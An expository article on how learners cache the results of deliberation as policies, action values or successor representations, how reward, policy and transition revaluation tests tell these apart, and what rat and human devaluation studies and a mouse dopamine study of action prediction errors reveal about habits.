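# Distilling deliberation into actions, values or predictive maps, and what each does when goals change

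## Policies, values and predictive maps, and how a changed goal tests them

In the study of decision-making, a cache is a stored result that a learner reuses instead of computing it again. For example, a chess player who has worked through a line may afterwards remember only the move, or only the verdict that the position favours White. Either memory saves planning time in the next game, but it can become outdated, for instance when the remembered move was a gamble for a win and the player now needs only a draw.

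Learners can store which action to take, how good a situation is, or which situations tend to follow from which. These can all produce the same behaviour while nothing changes, but they lead to different errors when the goal or the route to it changes. Neuroscientists use those errors to infer what an animal or a person has stored, and the same reasoning is relevant to where a trained computer program stores its goal.

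### The vocabulary of reward, value and search

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard setup. An agent in some situation, called a "state", takes an action, and a new state follows. A reward is a number that comes with a state or an action, and the agent's task is to collect as large a total as it can on average. Murphy also discusses the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected total of some such number, and notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Tests of changed goals need only the weaker assumption that moving the rewards around changes what the agent ought to do.

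A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It does not record what the actions are good for. The state value of a situation is the total future reward expected from it under a given policy. An action value is the total future reward expected from taking a given action in that situation and following the policy afterwards. Distant rewards usually count for less. Delaying a reward by k more steps multiplies its value by γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, ten more steps reduce a reward's value to about 35 per cent of what it was.

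An agent with action values can simply take the action with the highest value. State values alone are not enough to choose an action, because the agent also has to know where each action leads. A world model contains that knowledge, giving the next state each action leads to and the reward received there. Search means computing a choice at the moment of decision by following possible futures through a world model.

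Murphy gives the computation needed to examine every possible future as the number of situations times the number of actions, with that product raised to the power of the search depth. With three situations and two actions, looking ten steps ahead means about 60 million branches. Practical programs therefore often combine search with caching, stopping at some depth and using a stored state value for whatever lies beyond.

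Distillation means training a fast system to reproduce the results of a slower one, which here is search. Murphy describes how a search that samples possible futures can return a probability for each move, and how a policy can then be trained to match those probabilities, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. After this training, the policy alone produces in a single pass something close to what the search took many steps to find.

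A learner that caches answers gives up generality. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Predictive representations* that an agent with a world model can answer virtually any question about what will happen, given enough computing time. An agent that relies on a cache has stored answers to only a few questions and can't answer others.

### From the Bellman equation to the predictive map

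State values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = sum over a of π(a|s) × sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to s′, and R(s′) is the reward at s′. The value of a situation is the reward at the next situation plus that next situation's discounted value, averaged over the agent's possible actions and their possible outcomes.

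The recursion lets a learner build values up step by step, but it also makes stored values go wrong when a reward changes. V(s) depends on V(s′), which depends on the values after that, so changing one distant reward makes the stored value of every state that leads to it incorrect. A world model avoids this problem because, as Carvalho and colleagues point out, a blocked route or a changed reward usually alters only a small part of the model, whereas the cached values that depend on it are spread over many situations.

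The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, falls between the two. It follows from regrouping the sum. Unrolled, the Bellman equation adds up the expected reward one step ahead, then two steps ahead, and so on. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 paper on learning about several kinds of reward, shows the regrouping in one line of matrix algebra: collect the terms by place instead of by time, and the rewards factor out. What remains is

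V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s,s′)R(s′)

where M(s,s′) is the number of times the learner expects to visit s′ after being in s, with distant visits counting less. The table M is the successor representation, or predictive map. (Some authors count the current situation as the first visit and others start with the next one. Carvalho and colleagues do the latter, and the equations here follow them.) To get a value, the learner multiplies each expected visit by the reward at that place and adds up the results, with no simulation of futures at all. The cost is storage. A thousand situations need a thousand state values, but a predictive map of them has a million entries.

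M also depends on the policy. Its entries are the visits expected when the learner behaves in a particular way, so they reflect the learner's habits as well as the layout of the environment. In a small maze in Carvalho and colleagues' paper, the entry from one starting square to a square on the way to the goal is 0.16 if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it takes the shortest path, with the same walls in both cases. Under the shortest-path policy, the entries for squares off that path are zero, although the agent could walk to them at any time.

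### One choice, three changes

A learner begins at a place called Start, where going left leads to A and going right leads to B. At A, one action leads to X, where the reward is 4, and another leads to Y, where it is 0. B leads only to Z, where the reward is 5. There are no other rewards and no discounting, and the episode ends at X, Y or Z.

A trained learner goes Right at Start, and from A it goes to X. Its action values at Start are 4 for Left and 5 for Right. If it keeps a predictive map with one row for each action at Start, the row for Left holds one visit to A, one to X and none to Y. The row for Right holds one visit to B and one to Z.

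Now suppose Z falls to 1. Left becomes the better choice, by 4 to 1. This is called reward revaluation, where the reward at a later situation changes and the learner must adjust an earlier choice without retraining on that choice. The best-known animal version is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make a food unwanted and see whether the animal still works for it.

Suppose instead that Y rises to 10. Left is again better, by 10 to 5, but only if the learner takes a different action at A than before. This is policy revaluation, in which a new reward changes the best action in a later situation and so changes what the earlier choice leads to.

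In transition revaluation, the rewards stay the same but the routes change. Suppose the usual action at A now leads to Z, and the usual action at B leads to X. Left is then the better choice, by 5 to 4.

In each case the learner finds out about the change only at A, at B and below, and does not travel from Start until the test. The test depends on this restriction, which experiments with people also use. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024), participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a reward. They then saw altered sequences that began at the second stimulus, and finally chose between the two original starting points. Trial and error from the start could not help them, because they had not seen a sequence from there since the change.

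The table shows the choice at Start, where Left is always correct. This assumes the learner does not go back over its experience between the change and the test.

| What the learner uses at Start | Z falls to 1 (reward) | Y rises to 10 (policy) | Places reached from A and B swap (transition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | Right | Right | Right |
| Stored action values | Right | Right | Right |
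| Successor representation | **Left** | Right | Right |
| Full search through an updated world model | **Left** | **Left** | **Left** |
| Updated state values at A and B, plus one step of lookahead | **Left** | **Left** | **Left** |

Nothing that happens at B changes the stored policy's entry, "Right at Start", or the stored action values at Start, which remain 4 for Left and 5 for Right. The two stores are indistinguishable on these tests, but they differ once the learner makes a trip. If it goes Right after Z has fallen, and learns fast, its action value for Right drops to 1 and Left immediately looks better. A learner that stores only a policy has no value for Left to compare.

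The successor representation handles the fall in Z because it keeps rewards in a separate list. The learner changes one entry in that list and multiplies again, which gives 4 for Left and 1 for Right. When Y rises to 10, the learner updates the list correctly but multiplies the 10 by zero expected visits. When the routes swap, the rows for Start still have X under Left and Z under Right, and only new trips from Start would correct them. Search succeeds throughout because it uses only one-step facts, all of which the learner has had the chance to correct.

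Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, found the same pattern in simulated mazes, two of them modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. To test reward revaluation, the researchers let an agent with a successor representation explore at random, then repeatedly placed it on a newly rewarded square. On its first attempt from the start, it took the shortest path there. To test transition revaluation, they put a barrier across the learned route and let the agent discover it only from the adjacent square. Back at the start, the agent headed for the barrier. In a policy test, the agent first learned to walk to one reward. When a larger reward appeared in a corner that it habitually avoided, it kept going to the smaller one.

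The failures in the table depend less on simulation settings than the successes do. Russek and colleagues varied settings such as learning rates and found none that let a failing method pass, although methods that could pass sometimes failed. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, also found that success depended on the settings when they simulated learners on a more complex decision task. Learners with a successor representation handled changed rewards better than changed routes only when they discounted the future steeply. With mild discounting, they failed every kind of revaluation.

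### Changing the map, or refreshing it

The row for the successor representation also assumes that the learner built its map while following its trained habits. Musial and colleagues simulated an alternative in which the map reflects random choices, as it might if the learner built it during early exploration and then stopped updating it. Such a learner can pass policy revaluation. In the example, if it expects to choose X and Y equally often at A, its map's row for Left contains half a visit to each. When Y rises to 10, Left is worth 7 and Right is worth 5, so the learner switches to Left.

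The random-policy map can fail with other numbers. If Z falls only to 3, Left is still the better choice, by 4 to 3. But the random-policy map makes Left worth 2, so the learner stays with Right and fails a reward revaluation that it would have passed with the map of trained habits. A map built on random behaviour has an entry for every reachable place, but its predictions are for a learner that wastes half its visits to A. Passing or failing a policy test is therefore evidence about the policy behind the map, but only weak evidence about whether the learner has a map.

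Another possibility is to store one-step transitions and recompute M from them just before choosing. In Russek and colleagues' simulations, an agent that did this worked out that squares beyond the barrier were no longer reachable that way and took the detour. It still missed the larger reward in the corner, even though it knew about the reward and the maze's current layout, because it recomputed M as if it would keep following its old habits, which led away from the corner.

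A learner can also do this computation between decisions. In Dyna, a scheme devised by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the agent replays remembered or simulated steps while idle and updates its stored values as if the steps were happening. With enough replay, Russek and colleagues' agents passed all three tests using only stored action values to choose. A version that replayed experience to update a predictive map did equally well, after 10,000 replayed samples in the policy test. With too little replay, the agent with action values failed all three tests, while the agent with the map could still handle changed rewards.

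So a learner that passes every test may still have chosen by reading from a cache, if it recomputed the cache after the goal changed.

### How far one step of lookahead goes

The learner in the last row of the table stores state values and still gets every case right, which seems to contradict the idea that stored values are rigid. It succeeds because it uses the values at A and B, where it has just been retrained. After Z falls, B is worth 1. After Y rises, A is worth 10, because the learner has discovered at A that Y is the better option. After the swap, A is worth 5 and B is worth 4. At Start, the learner only needs a record that Left leads to A and Right leads to B to compare the two updated values.

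Suppose another place, C, lies between Start and A, so that Left leads to C and C leads to A. The learner does not visit C during retraining, so C keeps its old value of 4. When Y rises to 10, one step of lookahead from Start compares 4 at C with 5 at B, and the learner goes Right. When the routes swap, it compares an outdated 4 at C with a correct 4 at B and has no reason to prefer either. It still handles the fall in Z, because the change affects only B's side and B is one step away. If an unvisited place also lies between Start and B, the comparison returns to 4 against 5, and the learner chooses Right after all three changes.

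Full search still works with C added, because it continues to the end. The successor representation also keeps its one success, because its rows for Start list X and Z directly, however many places lie in between. A learner that stores a row of the map for each place, and reads it by looking one step ahead, gains and loses in the same way as the learner with state values. In the original small example, its relearned rows at A and B would let it handle the swap, but adding C would make it fail again.

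Russek and colleagues gave this kind of help to their comparison agent, which stored values and could look one step ahead. It still learned nothing about the route to the new reward, because all the squares in between were unvisited and kept their old values. It also failed the barrier and policy tests.

A learner's flexibility therefore depends on both what it caches and how much computation it does at decision time. To predict what an agent that stores values will do after a change, one also has to know how far it looks ahead before it reads those values, and whether its retraining covered the states where it reads them.

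This matters particularly in small experiments. If the test choice is one step from the retrained situations, a learner with state values and a little lookahead will look like a full planner. A longer corridor between the choice and those situations makes it possible to tell the two learners apart.

### Caches without deliberation

All of these stores can come out of search, but none of them has to. A learner can acquire state values by simply living through its environment and correcting itself after each step:

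V(s) ← V(s) + α[R(s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward obtained and the reward expected, where "obtained" includes the discounted value of the situation just reached. Over many trips, these corrections spread a reward's value back from where it occurs to the situations that lead to it. This method, called temporal-difference learning, needs no world model.

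The same kind of update works for the other stores. To update the predictive map, the learner compares the visits it expected with the place it has just reached plus the visits it expects from there. Policy gradient methods update a policy by adjusting the probabilities of actions directly, in the direction that raises total reward.

It is also not always possible to tell from cached values how they were learned. An agent with an accurate world model can compute the best possible values by sweeping through the model repeatedly. Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning for action values, uses no model, but Carvalho and colleagues note that it converges on the best action values with probability one if it keeps trying every action and the learning rate meets standard conditions. A learner that planned and one that never did can therefore end up with the same table of values, and if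 both then rely on that table alone, they will fail the same tests.

We know how a computer program acquired its policy, values or predictive map because somebody wrote the training procedure. We often don't know this about people and animals. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that much behavioural and neural evidence suggests people use predictive maps, but how they acquire them remains unknown. Researchers have often just assumed temporal-difference learning.

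Experiments can narrow this down by interfering with the updating. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening the rest periods between learning and test, or filling them with a distracting task. If flexibility drops, offline replay probably contributed to it. That result would still leave open whether deliberation was involved, since a Dyna agent can draw its replayed steps from a learned model of the world or from raw memories of what happened.

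## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

The outcome devaluation experiment is the standard test of whether an animal is acting on an outdated cache. It grew out of a dispute about what a rat learns when it presses a lever for food. The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, so that the sight of the lever comes to trigger pressing. Edward Tolman thought the rat learns that pressing produces food. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, Tolman's theory predicts that the rat will press less once it stops wanting the food or once pressing stops producing it. On Thorndike's theory, neither change should affect pressing until the rat has had new training.

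### Training, devaluation and a test without food

First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters make the food unwanted, either by letting the rat eat until it is full or by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they put the rat back with the lever, which now delivers nothing, and count its presses. A rat that presses less than one whose food is still good must have combined two things it learned separately, namely that pressing brings this food and that the food is now bad.

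If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, the rat could press, get a pellet that now disgusts it, and lower its cached value for pressing through trial and error. After a few such presses, a rat with only cached values would look like one that had worked out the consequences. Pressing also declines because no food comes, but this affects both groups, so comparing them still isolates the effect of devaluation. The devaluation is kept away from the lever for a similar reason, since nausea next to the lever might put the rat off the lever itself.

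Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiment, in which rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food for free. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for and others averse to the free food. The first group pressed significantly less than the second. Both groups had become averse to something they ate in the box, so general discomfort could not explain the difference. The rats seemed to know which food the lever produced.

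In 1982, Adams rewarded some rats for 100 lever presses and others for 500. After devaluation, the first group cut back, while the second pressed as much as if the food were still good. Psychologists took this as evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit, which they define as a response that the situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

The type of training matters as well as the amount. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained with a choice between actions that earned different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Klossek and colleagues found a similar effect in 42 children aged three and four, who touched butterfly pictures to play clips from two cartoons. Half always had both pictures to choose from, and the other half saw one at a time. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by showing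 its three clips five times. In the unrewarded test, only the children who had trained with a choice favoured the picture for the other cartoon. Both groups had earned only about 20 clips, so failing a devaluation test does not by itself show that long repetition has fixed an action.

### Damage to two parts of the striatum

The striatum lies deep in the brain, receives input from much of the cortex and helps select actions. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the upper outer part of the striatum, called the dorsolateral striatum, in some rats and gave others a sham operation that left the brain intact. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule, in which a press earns food only after some time has passed since the last reward. Such schedules are known to produce habits.

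The researchers paired the sugar with lithium chloride and confirmed that both groups then ate less of it, to a similar degree. The sham-operated rats kept pressing the lever for the sugar they now avoided, but the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less. Yin and colleagues concluded that the dorsolateral striatum is necessary for habits, and that without it the goal-directed system takes over.

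A second experiment added rats with damage to the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum. They also kept pressing, but so did the sham-operated rats, so this result alone cannot show what the dorsomedial striatum contributes. Russek and colleagues summarize other lesion studies that provide evidence of its role. Damage to the circuit through the dorsomedial striatum stops rats from adjusting after devaluation, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral circuit can adjust even after overtraining.

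These results suggest that overtrained rats still know what the lever produces, but that something other than this knowledge controls their pressing. If the rats had forgotten, damage elsewhere in the brain should not bring the knowledge back. It is therefore hard to treat habit as merely the weakening of goal-directed control.

### Habits as cached values

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that this "something else" is a store of cached values. In their account, the prefrontal cortex searches through a world model, while the dorsolateral striatum stores action values learned through temporal-difference learning. Satiety changes what search predicts from a press, but the stored value of pressing still reflects when the rat was hungry.

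In this account, each system estimates what an action is worth and how uncertain that estimate is, and the system with the less uncertain estimate controls behavior. Search makes good use of limited experience, because a single observation about where an action leads improves every plan that includes the action. But long searches need shortcuts, which cause errors that practice does not remove. Cached values are unreliable at first, because the learner updates each one partly from other values that are still poor, but they improve with experience.

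Invented numbers can illustrate how Adams's result could arise. Suppose the cached value of a press is typically wrong by 1/√n of a pellet after n rewarded presses, and search is always wrong by about 0.06. After 100 presses the cache's typical error is 0.10, so search controls the rat's behavior. After 500 it is about 0.045, so the cache takes over. If the food then goes bad, the cache's estimated error stays the same, because nothing has happened at the lever to change it. The rat keeps relying on the cache because it has the better record, even though the cached value is now wrong.

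When a rat chooses between two actions and two foods, its experience is spread over more values, so each takes longer to become reliable. This would delay the switch from deliberation to learned values, which may explain why Colwill and Rescorla's rats stayed flexible.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose a different rule for dividing control, in which the brain weighs the extra reward from planning against the effort it takes. A learner might then rely on its cache even when it knows that planning would be more accurate, because the gain is too small to justify the effort. The two rules suggest different ways to bring out a habit in the laboratory, the first by training for longer and the second by making planning require more effort at the time of the test.

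### Overtraining people

Experimenters first tried to produce habits in people through longer training. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then had them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group adjusted their key pressing less in response. This was still the only demonstration of overtrained habits in people in 2018, when *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, by de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, reported five failed attempts to produce them.

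| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist |
| Pressing pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earpiece |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people | Announcing that some coins now cost points |
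| Pressing keys for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal |

People adjusted well in all five experiments. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74 per cent for the disconnected wrist and by 2 per cent for the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but the pattern did not fit habit formation well, because the people with the most training were if anything more sensitive than the middle group. In the coin experiment and the two snack experiments, which closely copied Tricomi's, the data were about four times as likely if training did not affect sensitivity as if it did, which is moderate evidence that it did not.

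Some people did keep pressing for snacks they had eaten too much of, so habits may have been present without growing with practice. But *The evaluation of devaluation*, a 2026 critique of such studies, suggests other reasons why a full person might press. Participants did not have to eat the snacks at once, and may have wanted some for later. They may also have thought that earning more would count as doing well, or been bored. Pressing for any of these reasons would be goal-directed, and the objection applies to Tricomi's original result as well as to the replications.

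A different test did not reveal habits from longer training either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used Tolman's other prediction, making a response prevent the reward it had previously earned.

De Wit and colleagues suspected that healthy people form habits but easily override them when doing a simple task in a quiet laboratory. Tricomi's participants had been lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made their habits harder to override. Two experiments offer some support for the general idea. In one, described by Kool and colleagues, people made a series of choices, and their choices showed almost no sign of planning on trials where they also had to hold numbers in memory. In the other, overtrained people made more old, now incorrect responses when they had to answer within 300 to 600 milliseconds,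 but not when they had longer.

Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, tried to get the same effect without rushing participants. Participants moved an orange figure through a small cross-shaped maze, learning which key to press in each of its four arms. One group practised for 200 trials and the other for 600. Both then learned new rules for a blue figure, which swapped the correct keys for two of the arms. The test mixed orange and blue trials. The colour was visible only at the start of each trial, so participants had to remember which rules applied. They had three seconds in the final arm and could press as often as they liked, so a wrong key mattered little.

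Oh and Collins measured habit by how often people pressed the key that the other colour's rules required, corrected for random errors. They subtracted this rate on orange trials from the rate on blue trials, so a higher score meant a stronger tendency to follow the more practised rules. In the first version, the group with 600 trials scored 0.166 higher than the group with 200 among early responses (p = 0.011). In a second version with more game-like incentives, the difference was 0.154 (p = 0.040), with 48 people in the longer-trained group and 44 in the other. The difference had largely disappeared by the end of the three seconds, as people corrected themselves. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the longer-trained people were probably not just tired or confused.

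Four of the seven versions produced a reliable effect, but it is less clear that taxing control was the reason. When people could respond only once, the effect was no longer reliable (p = 0.146), as Oh and Collins had expected, though the difference between 0.146 and 0.011 is weak evidence. Removing the earlier steps of the trial should have made control easier, yet the effect remained (p = 0.020). Testing only the blue rules, which removed the need to switch, seemed if anything to strengthen the tendency to press the old keys, apparently because people stopped paying attention. Oh and Collins had to exclude 63 per cent of the participants in that version. The best-supported reading is that practice creates a fast impulse, which shows when people have little reason to suppress it.

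This experiment also changed which key was correct, not the value of the reward. It shows that practice can make behavior inflexible, but it does not reproduce Adams's finding that animals keep working for something they no longer want.

### A stored value or a stored action

A rat that keeps pressing the lever after devaluation may have stored either a value or a policy, because satiety would leave both unchanged. Thorndike's original theory was closer to a stored policy. The lesion results fit both accounts, because damage to the dorsolateral striatum would remove the habit whether that region stored a value or a policy.

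A stored value should depend on how large past rewards were, whereas an action propensity that grows through repetition should depend on how often the rat has pressed. If both stores start at zero and change by a fraction α of the remaining gap at each press, then after n presses that each earn r pellets:

stored value = r × [1 − (1 − α)^n]

stored propensity = 1 − (1 − α)^n

At α = 0.005, a rat that has made 500 presses for one pellet each has a stored value of 0.92 and a propensity of 0.92. A rat that has made 100 presses for three pellets each has a stored value of 1.18 but a propensity of only 0.39. After devaluation, the second rat should be more persistent if habits are cached values, provided that its habit system is in control, whereas the first should be more persistent if habits are cached actions. Adams's comparison of 100 and 500 presses could not distinguish these accounts, because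 stored value and propensity rise together when rewards are equal.

The experimenter would have to fix the number of presses, since rats may otherwise press more for bigger rewards. The prediction for actions also holds only if repetition alone trains the policy, because a policy trained by reward, as in policy gradient methods, can depend on reward size too. Later work in mice found a possible dopamine signal for learning by repetition.

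Older experiments with animals running down a straight alley suggest that training may produce stored actions. *Reward magnitude and instrumental responses* reports that after about 500 consistently rewarded runs, the size of the reward had little or no effect on performance. When rewards stopped after as few as 100 or so training runs, their earlier size made only a minimal difference. Stored actions would explain these results, but two different stored values could also produce the same speed if both were high enough to make the animals run as fast as they could. The experiments also did not devalue the food.

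Evidence from people also raises some doubt about cached values. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that compared people's sensitivity to devaluation with their behaviour in a separate two-step choice task. In that task, a first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and a reward may follow. Someone relying on cached values tends to repeat any first choice that ended in reward, even if it got there by the unusual route, whereas someone who plans takes the route into account. People who planned more were more sensitive to devaluation, as expected. If cached values drive habits, the strength of the cached-value pattern should have predicted who would fail the devaluation test, but it did not. However, de Wit's own results suggest that devaluation tests barely detect habits in people, in which case the cached-value measure had little to predict.

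A rat that stops pressing may have searched through a world model, as Daw and colleagues supposed, but a successor representation could also explain the change, since it too adjusts when only a reward changes. Russek and colleagues argue that the anatomy is compatible with a successor representation. The dorsomedial and dorsolateral circuits run in parallel, have similar structures and receive similar dopamine input, which would be surprising if one performed search and the other used an entirely different kind of learning.

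To tell whether a rat searches or relies on a predictive map, an experimenter would have to change the route from lever to sugar. The standard experiment makes the sugar disgusting but leaves that route intact, so it cannot show which method the rat used. For example, a press might turn on a light that is followed by sugar. With the lever out of reach, the rat would then learn that the light now leads to nothing. Once the lever is back, a rat that searches should stop pressing, while one that relies on its old map should carry on. People are worse at adjusting to changes of this kind than to changed rewards.

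## A dopamine signal in mice that teaches repetition without value

The habits of overtrained rats may be stored actions with no values attached. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that animals form such habits simply by repeating an action. This would require a teaching signal in the brain that depends on actions regardless of reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports finding one in mice.

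### Turning left or right for water

A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port, which set off half a second of short, overlapping tones. Mostly low tones meant water at one side port, and mostly high tones meant water at the other. The mouse got two microlitres for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one.

The researchers focused on the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Eleven mice that had this region destroyed before training learned more slowly than 10 controls and reached a lower peak performance. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations, was 2.04 for learning rate and 1.70 for peak performance, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. Killing only the dopamine neurons that supply this region had similar effects (d = 1.71 for learning rate and 2.39 for peak performance, with 9 treated mice and 5 controls).

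Trained mice also needed the tail of the striatum to perform well. Silencing it with a drug in five expert mice made their choices worse. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, which rats need to adjust after devaluation, had no such effect in three others. A different drug, which blocks a receptor involved in changing the connections between neurons, impaired learning when infused into the tail but did not affect expert mice. So the tail seems both to help mice learn and to store what they have learned.

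### What the dopamine tracked

The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail of the striatum in 10 mice and in the ventral striatum, which is lower and further forward, in 7. Ventral dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error, rising when water came and falling when it did not. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and barely changed with the outcome.

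This dopamine signal shrank as the movement became easier to predict from the sound, while ventral dopamine grew. A pure movement signal would have stayed the same size as long as the movement did.

| Comparison | Tail, during the turn | Ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Last training session against the first | Smaller (9 mice, d = 1.19) | Larger response to the sound (7 mice, d = 1.25) |
| Same action as last time after the same sound | Smaller (6 mice, d = 1.72) | Larger response to the sound (7 mice, d = 2.23) |
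| Familiar turn after an unfamiliar sound | Larger (6 mice, d = 1.81) | Smaller response to the sound (7 mice, d = 1.04) |
| More or less water than expected | No significant change | Changed as a reward prediction error should |

The decline remained after Greenstreet and colleagues subtracted the part of the signal that speed and turning angle could predict, a check they needed because mice move differently as they get better at a task. For the unfamiliar sound, they replaced one of the tone mixtures with white noise 150 trials into a session. The mice knew the turn well but had never made it after that noise. White noise alone, played while the mice wandered about, produced no significant response.

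To test whether the tail signal responds to reward, the researchers tripled the water on a random tenth of trials and withheld it on another tenth. In a separate experiment, they tripled the water at one port for the rest of the session. The signal did not change significantly in either experiment. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because a null result in so few mice cannot rule out a small effect. The researchers had also excluded eight mice whose recordings, aimed at the tail, showed reward responses. They imaged six of those brains and found every recording fibre outside the tail, which justifies those six exclusions. The other two exclusions rely on earlier findings that the tail has no reward responses.

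Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as air puffs. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

Recordings alone cannot show that a signal causes learning, so the researchers used light to release extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum in one hemisphere. They did this while the mouse was at the central port, on trials where the sound favoured the side opposite that hemisphere. Over the session the mice came to choose that side more often (d = 1.46 in 10 mice at low power and 2.07 in 7 mice at high power). The light did not change the choice on the stimulated trial itself, and the bias built up gradually, as it would with learning. Extra dopamine in the ventral striatum at the same moment had no significant effect, and neither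 did extra dopamine in the tail when the mouse reached the side port. The mice did not prefer places where they received the tail stimulation, so it was probably not acting as a reward.

Four mice were also more likely to repeat a choice on the next trial after a naturally larger tail response (d = 2.01).

### The action prediction error

The difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it is called the action prediction error. A store that learns from it follows this rule:

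A(s,a) ← A(s,a) + ε[taken(a) − A(s,a)]

A(s,a) is the strength of action a in situation s, and ε is the learning rate. The term taken(a) is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the others. For a task that ends after one choice, the corresponding update from a reward prediction error is:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r − Q(s,a)]

The reward r appears only in the second rule. To see the consequence, suppose a mouse hears the same sound four times in a task where water is unreliable. Both learning rates are 0.2 and everything starts at zero. Negative action prediction errors count as zero, so each update affects only the action taken. The model that Greenstreet and colleagues compared with their recordings also treats negative errors this way.

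| Trial | Strength of Left | Strength of Right | Value of Left | Value of Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Left, water | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2. Left, nothing | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3. Right, water | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 4. Left, nothing | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Left has failed twice in three attempts, and each failure strengthened it as much as a success would have. By the end, Left has the higher strength, although Right has the higher value. Like the dopamine in the tail, the error for Left shrinks with each repetition, from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64.

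### Copying whatever chose the action

With negative errors included, the average change in a strength is

ε[p(a|s) − A(s,a)]

where p(a|s) is how often the animal actually takes action a in situation s. The strength drifts towards that frequency and settles there. It makes no difference to the rule why the animal acted. If it chose by searching through a world model, the strengths become a record of what search recommended, and the animal can later produce the same choices without searching. That is distillation, and the reasons for the choices are lost in the process.

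The same expression shows why the rule cannot find good actions by itself. If the strengths alone set the animal's choices, p equals A and the average change is zero. The strengths may still drift by chance, but nothing in the rule moves them towards reward.

Learning from single actions also makes the copy noisy. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, point out that repetition models learn from the action taken, whereas their own model copies the full set of probabilities from which the action was drawn. AlphaZero's policy training also copies probabilities. If planning favours Left by 60 to 40, a learner trained on the probabilities gets this ratio from one example, while one trained only on actions needs many trials to distinguish 60 to 40 from 80 to 20.

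Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, built this kind of copying into a model of the striatum five years before the mouse results. In the model, a goal-directed system learns how much reward each action brings and proposes an action that suits the reward the animal currently wants. A habit system learns from the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one. As in Daw and colleagues' theory, a system has more influence when it is more certain, so the habit system contributes little at first. As it learns to mimic the goal-directed system, its errors shrink and its influence grows.

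Bogacz simulated devaluation after 120 and 360 training trials by setting the expected reward to zero. The model with more training responded more strongly just after devaluation, as overtrained rats do. Daw and colleagues' theory predicts the same result, but the habit system in Bogacz's model doesn't store a value that could become outdated.

The two theories make different predictions when the correct actions swap. Bogacz trained the model on two stimuli for 150 trials and then swapped their correct responses. The old habit kept getting stronger for about 20 more trials, because the model was still taking the old actions even though they were no longer rewarded. The habit weakened only after the goal-directed system had learned the new actions. A cached action value would start falling at the first outcome that was worse than expected.

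The teacher in this model is only loosely "goal-directed", because it learns the rewards of actions from experience and doesn't need to represent what leads to what. The habit system copies this reward learner, but it could copy a planner using the same rule.

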